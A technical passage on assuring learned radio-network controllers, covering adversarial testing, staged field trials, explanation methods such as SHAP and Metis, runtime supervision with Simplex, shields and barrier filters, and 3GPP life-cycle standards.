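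However, the delay columns show that the two learned controllers had the longest worst-case delays of all six, although no adversary was trying to lengthen delays beyond the ordinary level. Under the random patterns, Illinois used more capacity than either learned controller. On this evidence, Orca would probably suit someone moving large files, but not a railway that needs its messages within 20 ms.

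The "worst" results found may not be the worst possible. For four of the six controllers, the most harmful pattern came from an adversary trained against a different controller, so the adversaries trained against those four had missed a more harmful pattern. The patterns are still useful for diagnosis. Against LP, the capacity rose and fell in repeated bursts. Each burst left some packets in the queue, and after several bursts the resulting delay crossed a threshold and LP cut its sending rate sharply. It then recovered too slowly to use the next burst.

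Including harmful patterns in 20% of Orca's retraining raised its capacity use on one of them from 85.5% to 91.7%. However, its delay on ordinary synthetic patterns rose from 14.2 to 21.0 ms, and its capacity use on random patterns is unclear because the paper reports both 94.7% and 90.8%. Chen and colleagues tested the retrained version on the pattern that had defeated the old one, and a new adversary might find another that defeats it.

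The slicing controller should be compared with the rule it would replace, on the same traffic. The comparison should report the average, the slowest percentiles and the worst case found for each slice. A single throughput gain, like the one from Deutsche Telekom's laboratory test with Nokia, covers only the average.

### From the simulator to the live network

The choice of test data can change the size of a controller's advantage. With undisturbed measurements, Canopy used 94.3% of capacity on synthetic patterns, compared with 81.5% for BBR. On three patterns recorded in real networks, Canopy used 91.2% and BBR 90.1%, which reduced the lead from about 13 points to about 1. Both tests ran on the emulator, and a live network can differ further, as with the longer delays that O'Shea and colleagues measured with a live cell running.

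A digital twin is meant to narrow this gap. It is a simulator of one installation, which engineers update with real measurements. They can start it from the cell's current state and try an action without risk to anyone's calls. To find out how far to trust the twin, they can compare its predictions of the longest queue in each episode with what happened. If conformal prediction gives an error limit of 8 packets, a buffer limit of 100 becomes 92 in the twin. But that margin comes from episodes under the old controller, and the new one may take the cell into states that the twin models badly. A controller trained in the twin may also exploit the twin's errors, so a second, independent simulator makes a better test.

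In shadow operation, the new controller receives live measurements and computes its decisions, but the old controller still controls the system. This shows how the new controller responds to real inputs, whether it answers in time on the real hardware and where the two disagree. The test doesn't cover the new controller in closed loop, because every state comes from the old controller's actions. For example, if the old controller reserves 12 blocks and the new one would have reserved 8, the log doesn't show whether 8 would have been enough.

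Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe the same problem for a monitor that can brake a self-driving car. If the car brakes and nothing happens, the braking may have been unnecessary. An engineer has to use a model to estimate what would have happened without braking, and the model may be wrong. They also show that logs that record failures without their type can lead even an assessor who tries to be cautious to dangerously optimistic conclusions. A slicing log should therefore record whether each failure gave the railway too few blocks or too many.

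Only a field trial tests the controller in closed loop with the real plant, and running the trial in stages limits the harm if the controller fails. Aircraft makers already work this way. According to *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014), perhaps 1,000 test flights can't justify confidence in the whole life of an aircraft type, but together with the evidence from development they can justify the first six months with a small fleet, and experience from those months then supports the next six with a larger one.

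Bishop and colleagues calculate how long each stage may run, a limit they call the confidence horizon. Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a simple version. After t0 hours without failure, the chance of running another t hours without failure is t0/(t0 + t). Keeping that chance at 90% or more limits t to a ninth of t0. After 900 failure-free hours in one cell, the operator may therefore run 100 more cell-hours, which is ten hours across ten cells or one hour across a hundred. The formula assumes no prior knowledge, whereas Bishop and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference, so good prior evidence extends the horizon.

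A sensible first stage for the slicing controller is a cell without railway traffic, where the base station also enforces a minimum number of blocks for emergency calls. Failure-free hours there are little evidence of how the controller would perform at a busy junction, so the operator needs new evidence before moving to one. If the controller fails and engineers retrain it, they restart the count of failure-free hours, keeping only the earlier evidence they can justify carrying over.

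## Explaining the controller's decisions

Suppose a train driver's message arrives late during a field trial, and the log shows that the controller reserved three blocks for the low-delay slice when the message needed ten. The operator has to find out why before the trial continues. The log contains the measurements and the action, but the reason is spread over thousands of weights. An explanation connects the action to something a person can check, such as the measurement that mattered most or a rule that leads to the same decision.

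### Attribution

Attribution divides the credit for a decision among the inputs. The best-known method, SHAP, approximates Shapley values, which come from game theory. Take a controller with only two inputs:

| Queue | Last guarantee | Blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | Met | 3 |
| Long | Met | 7 |
| Empty | Missed | 5 |
| Long | Missed | 15 |

A slice with a long queue and a missed guarantee gets 15 blocks, 12 more than the baseline in the first row. If the queue changes first, it adds 4 blocks and the missed guarantee then adds 8. In the other order, the missed guarantee adds 2 and the queue adds 10. The Shapley value is the average over both orders, which is 7 for the queue and 5 for the missed guarantee. For n inputs, the value of input i is

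φ_i = Σ_S |S|!·(n − |S| − 1)!/n! · [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)],

where S runs over all sets of the other inputs, and f(S) is the output when the inputs in S have their actual values and the rest have their baseline values.

The values always add up to the difference from the baseline, so they depend on which baseline the engineer chooses. If the baseline is a long queue with a met guarantee, the method attributes all 8 blocks to the missed guarantee and none to the queue. The values also don't show what the controller would do with a queue half as long.

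*EXPLORA* (Fiandrino, Bonati and colleagues, 2023) applied SHAP to the slicing controller from the first section. SHAP scored the nine outputs of the compressing network, but those outputs mean nothing to an operator. Treating the two networks as one would give scores for the 90 real measurements, but an exact calculation would then need 2^90 sets of inputs instead of 2^9.

Explaining the data of an experiment with four or more users took 26 hours. Soundrarajan and colleagues also warn that SHAP can take hours to produce a global explanation, which covers the controller's general behaviour. Explaining a single decision takes far less time. On a smaller task, *SIA* (Jabbari, Duttagupta and colleagues, 2026) reports 141 ms for SHAP and 159 ms for LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one input. An explanation that takes 141 ms would fit between two slicing decisions, and an engineer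 investigating a late message afterwards can wait longer.

### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual is the nearest input that leads to a different decision:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖ subject to π(x′) ≠ π(x).

For the late message, the engineer would look for the nearest input for which the controller reserves at least ten blocks. The engineer might find that the controller would have reserved them if 400 more bytes had been waiting. Ordinary optimisation can find such an input, and a verifier can prove that no closer one exists.

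The counterexample in which tiny changes raised an allocation from 3 blocks to 29 is also a counterfactual. It shows that no real difference in the cell's state explains why the controller chose 3 blocks instead of 29.

### Trees that imitate the network

A decision tree asks a series of questions such as "is the buffer below 5 seconds?" and ends in an action. Meng, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting Deep Learning-Based Networking Systems*, presented Metis, which fits such a tree to a trained network:

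1. Run the network and record the states it visits and the actions it takes.
2. Fit a tree to these records and let it control the system. When it drifts into unfamiliar states, give control back to the network, record its actions there and refit the tree.
3. Resample the records so that states in which a wrong action is costly appear more often. The weight of a state s is V(s) − min_a Q(s, a), where V is the expected future reward and Q is the expected future reward if the controller takes action a first.
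4. Prune the branches that contribute least.

The tree for Pensieve, the video controller, had 200 leaves and chose the same bitrate as the network in 84.3% of cases. A tree for AuTO, which schedules data flows in data centres, matched its network's decisions in 93.6% of cases. Building a tree took less than 40 seconds. When the trees replaced the networks, performance fell by less than 0.6% for Pensieve and less than 2% for AuTO.

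The Pensieve tree's decisions differed from the network's in nearly one in six cases, yet video quality hardly changed, presumably because neighbouring bitrates are often about equally good. A tree can therefore perform as well as the network without describing it accurately. A tree can also be too large to read. In later tests by Jabbari and colleagues, Metis produced trees of 3,200 to 5,000 nodes that took about half an hour to retrain.

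### Graphs of what the controller does

Trees did much worse on the slicing controller than on Pensieve. The trees that Fiandrino and colleagues fitted matched only 19% to 59% of the slicing controller's actions in six test configurations. Pensieve chooses among six bitrates, whereas the slicing controller chooses among 31,752 combinations of block divisions and scheduling rules.

Their own tool, EXPLORA, records the controller's actions in a graph. Each node is an action and stores the bitrates, packet counts and queue lengths that followed it, and the edges show which action came next. A small tree then summarises the graph. It showed that the version of the controller trained for high bitrates tended to keep its division of blocks while the bitrate was steady. Producing the explanation took 2.3 seconds on average. The explanation describes what followed an action, which the action did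 not necessarily cause, since a bitrate can also fall because fewer packets arrive.

In *SymbXRL*, Duttagupta, Jabbari and colleagues (2026) reduced the graph from 31,752 possible nodes to 180 by replacing numbers with logical terms such as "queue increasing, top quarter". They judged the explanations by how compact and clear they were. They also found that the version trained to keep the low-delay queue short did so only slightly better than the version trained for high bitrates. Changing the weights in the reward had not been enough, which matters to anyone buying a "low-delay" controller.

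SIA, the tool by Jabbari and colleagues, explains controllers that also receive forecasts. It keeps a separate graph of at most 45 nodes for each measurement k, and scores the measurement's influence on a decision as

influence(k) = D(P_k ‖ P) · δ.

P_k is the distribution of past actions when measurement k was in its present category, and P is the average of these distributions over all measurements. D, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much P_k and P differ. The factor δ shrinks if the controller's action is far from the most common past action for that category. The whole calculation takes 0.65 ms.

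SIA is fast because it counts past decisions instead of querying the network, but this means its score cannot always distinguish a measurement the network uses from one that is only correlated with it. For example, if queue length and packet count always rise together, they have the same P_k and get the same score, even if the network ignores packet count. SHAP could separate them by changing one while holding the other fixed.

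All three tools can also override the controller with an action that worked better in similar conditions. With these overrides, EXPLORA raised the median bitrate by 4%, SymbXRL raised the median reward of an antenna scheduler by 12%, and SIA raised the slicing controller's reward by 25.7%. However, the base station receives actions that the neural network did not choose, so a proof about the neural network no longer covers them.

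### What an explanation is evidence of

Suppose a decision tree agrees with the slicing controller on 99% of recorded states, and the low-delay queue is nearly full in 1% of them. The disagreements may all fall in that 1%, which is 3,456 decisions a day. The tree could reserve ten blocks each time while the controller reserves three, and an engineer who read the tree would wrongly conclude that the controller protects the railway.

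The tree can easily disagree with the controller in rare hazardous states, because it has few examples of them to learn from and pruning removes branches that affect few records. The resampling step in Metis reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. Engineers should therefore measure agreement separately on hazardous states. If the tree and the controller agree on 300 independently sampled hazardous states, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that they disagree in at most 1% of such states.

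An ordinary network verifier can go further and prove that the tree and the network agree. For each leaf of the tree, the engineer checks whether the network ever chooses a different action in the box of inputs that the leaf covers. For a Pensieve tree with 200 leaves and six bitrates, checking each leaf against the five other bitrates takes 1,000 queries. If the proof succeeds for a leaf, the tree and the network choose the same action throughout its box, so the engineer can rely on that leaf as a description of the network. Otherwise, the verifier returns a state in which they differ. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) describes methods that instead produce boxes listing the unsafe regions of the state space, which show an engineer where a controller fails as well as that it does.

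Unlike proofs, explanations can reveal faults nobody thought to specify. Meng and colleagues noticed that Pensieve hardly ever chose two of its six bitrates, 1,200 and 2,850 kb/s. On a steady 3,000 kb/s link, the best choice is always 2,850, but Pensieve chose it only 0.4% of the time and otherwise switched between 1,850 and 4,300. Nobody had required a video controller to use its middle bitrates. Counting the controller's decisions was enough to reveal the fault, and an earlier study had already reported it, but the tree made it easy to repair. After Meng and colleagues added more examples of the neglected bitrates to the tree's training data, it performed about 1% better than the network on average.

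SIA exposed a less visible fault in a version of Pensieve that received bandwidth forecasts. The network's inputs included eight bandwidth values, four of them forecasts, and eight past or current throughput values. The controller's choices depended most on the bandwidth values just after the present and, among the throughput values, on one from two steps in the past. Jabbari and colleagues concluded that the network had learned to rely on positions in a list, regardless of the times they represented. After they gave both lists the same layout and retrained the network, its average bitrate was 9% higher than without forecasts, compared with 1.8% higher for the faulty version. The new version also received forecasts of throughput and delay, from a different forecasting model, so the layout may account for only part of the gain.

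Once an explanation reveals a fault, the engineer can add a matching property to the specification and have a verifier check it after every retraining.

### Explanations that come with a proof

A formal explanation is a set of inputs that provably fixes the decision. If E is such a set for the state v, then

for all x: (x_i = v_i for every i in E) ⟹ π(x) = π(v).

For example, a formal explanation might show that the low-delay queue and the slice's channel quality are enough to fix the decision at 12 blocks, whatever the other 17 inputs are. Computing one takes a verifier and a simple loop:

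1. Start with every input fixed at its actual value.
2. Free one input and ask the verifier whether the decision can now change.
3. If it can't, leave the input free. If it can, fix the input again.
4. Repeat for the remaining inputs.

The explanation the loop finds is minimal, so no input in it can be dropped, but it may not be the smallest one. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (Bassan, Amir et al., 2023) gives an example with three inputs, each 0 or 1. When all three are 1, fixing the first two guarantees the decision, but so does fixing the third alone. Which explanation the loop finds depends on the order in which it frees the inputs. A decision may therefore have no single reason, because two correct explanations can have no input in common.

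The direct way to explain a sequence of decisions is to unroll the closed loop and explain all the steps together, but this makes every query larger. Explaining each step separately is faster, but the result may include inputs that an earlier step already determines. Bassan and colleagues instead hold all later states fixed while they shorten the explanation of an earlier one, so each query covers only the steps up to that point. On navigation tasks, their method was faster than earlier formal methods and gave smaller explanations.

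The main obstacle is computation time. The loop needs one round of verification per input, and each round can be as hard as any other proof about the network. For a slicing controller with 19 inputs and 30 levels, explaining one decision could take 19·29 = 551 solver queries. If a query times out, the engineer can keep that input fixed, and the explanation is still correct but may be longer than necessary. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) reports about an hour per image for networks with tens of millions of weights, even though their developers had trained them to be easy to verify.

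Simplifying the network before explaining it can save time. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher et al., 2025) builds a much smaller network whose sufficient explanations are also sufficient for the original. *FAME* (2026) uses a related kind of abstraction to explain an image network for which exact methods are impractical. However, a formal explanation covers only one state and doesn't show that the decision was right.

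### Looking inside the network

Researchers who study image and language models also examine individual neurons to see which features activate them. Meng and colleagues decided against this for networked systems, reasoning that operators want to know which measurements lead to which action. EXPLORA, SymbXRL and SIA likewise work from records of measurements and actions.

The network's final scores are easier to interpret than its neurons and can still be informative. On the 3,000 kb/s link, Pensieve's scores showed that it had little confidence in any of the bitrates it was switching between. Logging the scores with each action adds almost no overhead and would show whether the 3 blocks in the late-message case were a clear choice or a near tie.

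### Replacing the network with a readable policy

If a tree or a formula performs well enough, it can take over from the network. Lu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning*, do this with DeRAN. For slicing, it first condenses 12 measurements into four quantities between 0 and 1: broadband demand (c0), stress on the low-delay slice (c1), slice load (c2) and channel quality (c3). A program then searches for short formulas that reproduce the network's outputs. One formula for the low-delay slice was

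z = 1.74·c1 + 1.26·c1² + 0.62·c1·c2 − 0.74·c3.

An engineer can prove by hand that more stress always raises the slice's score, because the formula's slope in c1, 1.74 + 2.52·c1 + 0.62·c2, is always positive. The other two slices' scores fall as c1 rises, so the low-delay slice's share can't shrink as long as shares follow the scores. The proof doesn't cover the raw measurements, though, because small neural networks compute the four quantities from them. To show that a longer delay never makes the slice lose blocks, a verifier would also have to check the network that computes c1.

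DeRAN produced three rules for when a phone should switch cells, which is called a handover. The first permits a switch if the other cell's signal is clearly stronger and that cell isn't too busy. The second permits one if the current signal is weak and the other is good, regardless of load. Anyone reading the second rule can see that it may send phones to an overloaded cell, and can decide whether that is acceptable.

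Lu, Yan and colleagues tested DeRAN on an indoor 5G network with 14 smartphones and compared it with trees and graphs built from the same slicing controller:

| Slicing policy | Median reward | 99th-percentile computing time | Symbols in the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.75 | 3,800 µs | Not applicable |
| DeRAN | 0.65 | 265 µs | 56 |
| SymbXRL | 0.55 | 950 µs | 206 |
| Metis | 0.38 | 110 µs | 532 |

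Over whole runs, DeRAN kept 78% of the network's reward for slicing and 87% for handovers. But it missed fewer throughput targets in the slicing test, 3.6% against the network's 7.4%. This improvement came from a final stage that corrects impossible divisions of blocks and, when another small network estimates a high risk, substitutes a stored division that worked before. Without this stage, the formulas kept only 62% of the reward and missed 17.6% of the targets. The same stage could be placed after the original network, but the published comparison doesn't include that combination. The substitution can also break the rule about stress that the formulas satisfy.

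Readable policies are much easier to verify than networks. To check that a tree reserves at least ten blocks when 4,500 to 5,000 bytes are waiting, a program only has to look up every leaf that overlaps this range. Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020), in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, used this advantage during training, when verifying a network after every update would take too long. Their method starts from a verified symbolic policy, improves it using a neural network and converts the result back into a safe symbolic policy without verifying the network.

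After the replacement, it no longer matters how closely the policy imitates the network. It needs its own closed-loop proof and its own tests.

A slicing controller is a good candidate for replacement with a short rule because an operator can name the few quantities that should determine its decisions. If the low-delay slice carries railway traffic, being able to check the rule line by line may justify losing a fifth of the reward. Replacement would not suit a neural receiver, since its inputs are thousands of raw radio samples that no short rule could describe. It is also not worthwhile if a verifier can already prove the required properties of the network, as it can for many small ones.

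## Supervising the controller while it runs

Sometimes a verifier runs out of time on a controller that no short rule can replace. An operator can still use such a controller safely if a simple program checks it while it runs and a trusted controller takes over before harm becomes unavoidable. The safety proof then has to cover only the checking program and the trusted controller, which engineers can keep small, so the network can be any size.

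### The Simplex architecture

Simplex, the standard design for supervising a controller at runtime, has three parts. The learned controller proposes an action at every step. A fallback controller, simple enough to prove safe, can replace it. A decision module, made up of a runtime monitor and a switch, determines which of the two controls the plant.

The supervisor has to switch to the fallback controller while the fallback can still recover. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines the recoverable states as a set R of safe states from which the fallback always keeps the system in R. A car that is too close to an obstacle to stop, but has not yet hit it, is in a safe state but not a recoverable one.

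Take again the buffer that holds 100 packets and receives up to 20 in each step, after the controller has sent some. Let the fallback send 30 packets per step, or all of them if fewer are waiting. It can start from any count up to 100 without an overflow, so all these states are recoverable. The guarantee then rests on four proofs:

1. From every state in R, the fallback keeps the plant in R and computes its action in time.
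2. Whenever the monitor leaves the learned controller in charge, the plant will still be in R when the fallback can next take over, whatever the learned controller does until then.
3. The switch takes effect within a known time, even if the learned controller's program has crashed or is hogging the processor.
4. Handing control back to the learned controller doesn't take the plant out of R.

None of these four proofs involves the network's weights, so they remain valid after retraining. They depend on the plant model, including the limit of 20 arrivals. *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning* (Mitsch) describes monitors that check such assumptions as well as the controller's actions. ModelPlex, the program that turns a proven control envelope into a formula, can generate both checks. Evaluating the formula takes little more than arithmetic. For the buffer, the monitor would raise an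 alarm if 21 packets arrived in one step, but the buffer might already have overflowed.

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a Simplex system for a wheeled robot that follows a path. The decision module took 0.028 ms on average and 4.13 ms at worst, less than a tenth of the control period. The recoverable states were computed in advance because a careful calculation is too slow to run live, and a crude one gives too small a set, which makes the module switch earlier than necessary. The module can choose among several fallback controllers, since each can recover from states that others can't.

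### How early the switch has to happen

The timing condition is

t_monitor + t_switch + t_fallback < t_harm,

where t_harm is the shortest time in which the plant could get from its present state to one from which the fallback can't recover. The other three terms are worst cases. The slowest decision of Jäger and colleagues' module took almost 150 times as long as the average one.

In the buffer, the worst a learned controller can do is send nothing, which adds up to 20 packets per step. Suppose the fallback takes effect d steps after the measurement that triggers it. The count can rise by 20·d in that time, and by another 20 between the last measurement that looked fine and the one that triggers the switch. The learned controller may therefore stay in charge only while

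b ≤ 100 − 20·(d + 1).

| Delay before the fallback acts | Highest count at which the learned controller may stay in charge |
|---|---|
| None | 80 packets |
| 1 step | 60 packets |
| 2 steps | 40 packets |
| 3 steps | 20 packets |
| 4 steps | 0 packets |

At four decisions a second, a one-second delay means the learned controller may act only when the buffer is empty. Even a perfectly accurate monitor would be useless with that delay.

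The railway example is stricter still, because its messages have to leave within 20 ms but the slicing controller receives new measurements only every 250 ms. By the time the measurements show a growing queue, the messages are already late. Supervision can help only if a supervisor checks the division of blocks before the base station applies it, or if the base station enforces the minimum itself.

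### Shields

A shield checks each action before it reaches the plant. It can replace a forbidden action with one from the fallback, or it can remove forbidden actions before the network chooses the highest-scoring one that remains. With 5,000 bytes waiting in the low-delay slice, the second method would remove every level below 10 blocks. This method requires a proof that at least one action is always left. None would be left if three slices each needed 40% of the blocks at once.

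The shield must permit only actions that leave the plant in a recoverable state. For the buffer without delay, this means b − s + 20 ≤ 100, where b is the number of packets waiting and s is the number sent, so the controller has to send at least b − 80. With 85 packets waiting, sending 5 is enough. A monitor that ignores the proposed action would switch to the fallback at 85 packets, so checking the action keeps the learned controller in control more often.

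Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, tried both methods on a network that drives a simulated car on a motorway by braking, accelerating or doing neither. They ran 1,000 simulations for each case:

| Traffic | Measure | Network alone | Fallback replaces unsafe actions | Network chooses among safe actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other cars rarely brake | Reward | 17.63 | 16.72 | 17.63 |
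| | Crashes | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Other cars often brake | Reward | 5.44 | 16.47 | 16.47 |
| | Crashes | 99.6% | 0% | 0% |

The unsupervised network never crashed in the first kind of traffic, the simulator's default, but crashed almost every time in the second. Both methods prevented every crash. In the default traffic, replacing actions reduced the reward by 5%, while choosing among safe actions did not reduce it.

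### Filters based on barrier functions

When actions are continuous, a filter can change the proposed action just enough to make it safe. It uses a barrier function B, which is at most zero in the states from which the system can stay safe, and solves

minimise ‖u − π(x)‖² subject to B(f(x, u)) ≤ (1 − α)·B(x),

where u is the action that the plant receives and α lies between 0 and 1. The constraint lets the state use up at most the fraction α of its remaining distance to the boundary in one step. For the buffer, B = b − 100, and the constraint becomes

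s ≥ 20 − α·(100 − b).

With α = 1, this is the shield's rule. With α = 0.5 and 80 packets waiting, the filter raises any proposal below 10 packets to 10, whereas the shield would permit zero. A smaller α makes the filter intervene earlier but less abruptly.

The buffer's filter is a one-line formula, but for many plants the filter must solve an optimisation problem in every control period. Jäger and colleagues point out that the solving time is hard to bound when the plant responds nonlinearly to the action, and that limits on the action can leave the problem without a solution. If the solver fails or finishes late, the safety guarantee no longer holds. Near the boundary, small fluctuations can also turn the constraint on and off repeatedly, making the action jump back and forth and wearing out motors and valves.

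Blending avoids these jumps by mixing the two controllers' actions, with more weight on the fallback as danger approaches. The mixture is hard to prove safe, even if each controller is safe on its own. For example, if one controller steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, averaging their actions can send the vehicle straight into it.

### Unfamiliar inputs and drift

Unlike the methods described so far, a detector of unfamiliar inputs doesn't need a plant model. It needs only data, because it compares the controller's current inputs with the inputs it was trained on.

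If a verifier has proved a property for a box of inputs, the monitor can check exactly whether the current input lies in that box and call the fallback when it doesn't. For a slicing controller with 19 inputs, this takes 38 comparisons. The check also makes partial proofs useful. The solvers proved all three properties of the congestion controller Aurora on the middle 70% of each input's range, so Aurora could act within that region, with a conventional algorithm handling all other inputs.

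Inputs can also be unfamiliar in combination. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance D, given by

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ),

where μ is the mean of the training inputs and Σ is their covariance matrix. Suppose queue length and packets sent have a correlation of 0.9. If both are two standard deviations above average, D is 2.1. If the queue is equally long but the number of packets sent is two standard deviations below average, D is 8.9, although neither value is unusual by itself.

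Slow drift calls for a running total, such as

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + z(t) − 0.5),

where z(t) is the amount by which the current distance exceeds its usual average. If the average distance rises by 1 and the alarm threshold is 5, the alarm comes after about ten steps, or 2.5 seconds for the slicing controller. That is far too slow to save the buffer, but fast enough to tell an operator that the controller needs retraining.

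Monitoring performance alone can miss a change of surroundings. Huang, Fan Chiang and colleagues (2025), in *AI/ML Life-Cycle Management for Interoperable AI-Native RAN*, simulated a neural network that compresses a phone's description of its radio channel. They trained one version for small urban cells and another for large ones, then moved the phone from a small cell to a large one. Switching to the matching version improved the accuracy of the reconstructed description by about 10%. However, accuracy can rise after such a move even with the wrong version, because the channel in large cells is simpler, so a monitor that switches only when accuracy drops would have kept the wrong version.

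A detector that flags unfamiliar inputs can raise false alarms and can also miss dangerous inputs. The slicing controller cut a struggling slice from 9 blocks to 1 in a busy cell with half-full queues, and a detector trained on busy cells would probably accept that input.

### Decision trees beside the slicing controller

Soundrarajan and colleagues built a monitor for the slicing controller that acts every 250 ms. The monitor infers which of the three slices a user belongs to from that user's bitrate, packet count and buffer size. It relies on each slice having a recognisable pattern when the controller behaves as it did in training. The operator already knows the correct slice, so a wrong inference suggests that something has changed.

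The monitor uses XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Soundrarajan and colleagues kept the trees shallow so they would run fast, and trained them on less than 0.1% of the samples used to train the controller. They tested the monitor on 10,000 samples for each version of the controller. The log for the version trained for high bitrates was too short, so they added synthetic samples from a generative model.

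| Controller trained for | Accuracy | Broadband users recognised | Simple devices recognised | Low-delay users recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High bitrate | 82% | 81% | 82% | 81% |
| Short low-delay queue | 91% | 98% | 87% | 87% |

Random guessing would be right about a third of the time. Soundrarajan and colleagues say accuracy is lower in the first row because the patterns of broadband users and simple devices overlap. They conclude from the high accuracy that the controllers work robustly.

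That conclusion is stronger than the test supports, because the trees never receive the controller's action. If the controller reserves three blocks when the railway needs ten, the monitor can detect the error only once the measurements look wrong for a low-delay user. Soundrarajan and colleagues describe the check as one of consistency, not a formal guarantee. The trees have learned what is usual from samples, and a controller can repeat in operation a mistake it made in training.

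When the controller is working properly, every error the monitor makes is a false alarm. At 345,600 decisions a day, an error rate of 18% produces about 62,000 false alarms per user each day, or one every 1.4 seconds. An error rate of 9% produces about 31,000. If the controller makes three or four real mistakes a day, only about one alarm in 9,000 would be real at the 9% rate, even if the monitor caught every mistake.

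Waiting for five wrong predictions in a row before triggering a fallback would reduce false alarms, but the fifth comes a full second after the first, which by itself uses up the buffer's whole margin. With a 9% error rate, there would be about two false alarms per day if errors were independent. The true number would be higher, because traffic that looks odd once will probably look odd again a quarter of a second later. The trees are better suited to helping engineers find users and times worth investigating than to triggering a fallback.

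### Monitoring and fallback in 3GPP standards

3GPP, the partnership that writes the specifications for mobile networks, has begun to standardise the supervision of AI in the radio interface, which it calls life-cycle management. 3GPP's *Introduction of AI/ML for NR Air interface feature in TS38.300* (2025) lists beam management, radio channel prediction and positioning as the uses covered in Release 19, but does not list slicing controllers.

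The procedure for a model that runs on the phone appears in 3GPP's *38.300 v19.3.0*:

1. The phone reports which AI functions it supports, and the base station configures some of them.
2. The phone reports which of these are applicable under current conditions.
3. The base station starts performance monitoring. The phone sends it either raw measurements or finished performance figures.
4. If an active function stops being applicable, the phone reports this but does not switch the function off itself.
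5. The base station "should deactivate or release" the function.

In 3GPP documents, "should" marks a recommendation. Until the base station acts, the phone keeps using a function it has reported as inapplicable. If the model runs in the base station instead, the base station monitors it and doesn't send its decisions to the phone. According to Huang and colleagues, the base station can keep the model, switch to another or return to a conventional procedure.

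Kumar (2026), in *Toward a Layer-2 Trigger for AI/ML Lifecycle Management in 6G*, found no time limit for switching or fallback in the work plans for Releases 19 and 20. Without one, nobody can check the timing condition from the specification alone. Lin (2026), in *Toward AI-Native 6G Air Interface*, proposes filling this gap in 6G by giving each AI mode a conventional mode to return to, with defined triggers, a time at which the return takes effect and a stricter condition for re-entering the AI mode.

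The table shows the status of the releases in December 2026. The dates for Release 20 come from Jain and Chen's *3GPP Release 20* (2026), and the date for Release 21 comes from the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *3GPP approves timelines for Release 21* (2026).

| Release | AI in the radio interface | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | Study of the life cycle | Finished |
| 19 | The three functions above | Frozen, with conformance tests for phones continuing through 2026 |
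| 20 | Models split between phone and base station, with fallback under discussion | Protocols due to freeze in March 2027, message formats in June 2027 |
| 21 | First 6G specifications | Second functional freeze due in June 2028 |

Release 20 also includes 6G studies, but these will produce only reports, according to Critical Comms' *3GPP freezes Release 19 and progress begins on 6G*.

### What a late handover costs

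Kumar also measured how quickly a fallback loses its value when the command to use it arrives late. In a simple simulation of one cell, conditions change at the moment a new controller takes over from a trusted one. Kumar trained 150 new controllers of varying quality and ran each 20 times under three strategies. The first never goes back. The second returns to the trusted controller when performance falls below a threshold. The third blends the two controllers and reduces the new one's weight when the system becomes less stable. The table gives the average accumulated violation of the service agreement:

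| Extra delay | Never go back | Return at a threshold | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.02 | 20.53 | 7.57 |
| 5 steps | 47.02 | 46.29 | 34.97 |
| 40 steps | 47.02 | Not stated | 44.38 |

Five steps of delay removed 97% of the benefit of returning at a threshold. Kumar's steps have no fixed length in milliseconds, so the figures can't be used to set a delay limit for a real network. The trusted controller was also a neural network, so the test provides little evidence of how a conventional algorithm would have performed.

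Two systems described earlier fall back on conventional or stored decisions. The OCUDU platform does so when a recommendation arrives late, and DeRAN when it estimates a high risk.

Kumar recommends that every node keep a fallback it can start by itself after a timeout. A base station that has to wait for a command from elsewhere may lose the connection just when it needs the fallback.

### How supervision fails

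A decision module with a single threshold can switch back and forth between controllers as the queue fluctuates around that threshold. The traditional Simplex design avoids this by never returning control to the learned controller, as Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) note in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, but this means one false alarm disables the learned controller permanently. Their design can return control to the network and retrains it after unsafe actions.

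Returning control safely to the neural network usually requires a second threshold or a minimum waiting time. For the buffer with one step of delay, the module could switch to the fallback above 60 packets and switch back only below 40. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) requires the fallback to keep control long enough to stabilise the system. For radio networks, Huang and colleagues still consider the choice of such margins an open problem.

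A fallback that nobody has tried under real conditions may fail when it is needed. The OCUDU platform's neural equaliser never triggered its fallback in the recorded runs, which is a good sign for the equaliser but means that those runs did not test the fallback. Prebet and colleagues sampled thousands of crashes of a retrained driving network and checked whether braking, their fallback, would have prevented them. In 221 cases the car still crashed, although braking had been proved safe. They attribute this to the simulator, which moves cars in small steps, so whether a collision occurs can depend on the step size. An operator can look for such mismatches by deliberately switching to the fallback, first on quiet nights and later under load.

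If the monitor and the controller share their inputs, one fault can cause errors in both. Soundrarajan and colleagues' trees use the same measurements as the slicing controller. After the kilobyte mistake described earlier, a low-delay user's full buffer would appear almost empty in those measurements, which the trees treat as normal. Kumar warns that an attacker who falsifies the monitor's inputs can make the network issue a genuine but wrong command to switch, or keep a bad model running. The monitor should have at least one input that the controller doesn't use, such as the base station's direct count of late packets.

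Finally, fallbacks can be so frequent that the learned controller is no longer worth using. Suppose each alarm from the decision trees switched control to the fallback for five seconds. With an 18% error rate and a single user, the learned controller would run only about 22% of the time. If it performs 10% better than the fallback, the overall gain would be about 2%, before counting any disturbance from switching.

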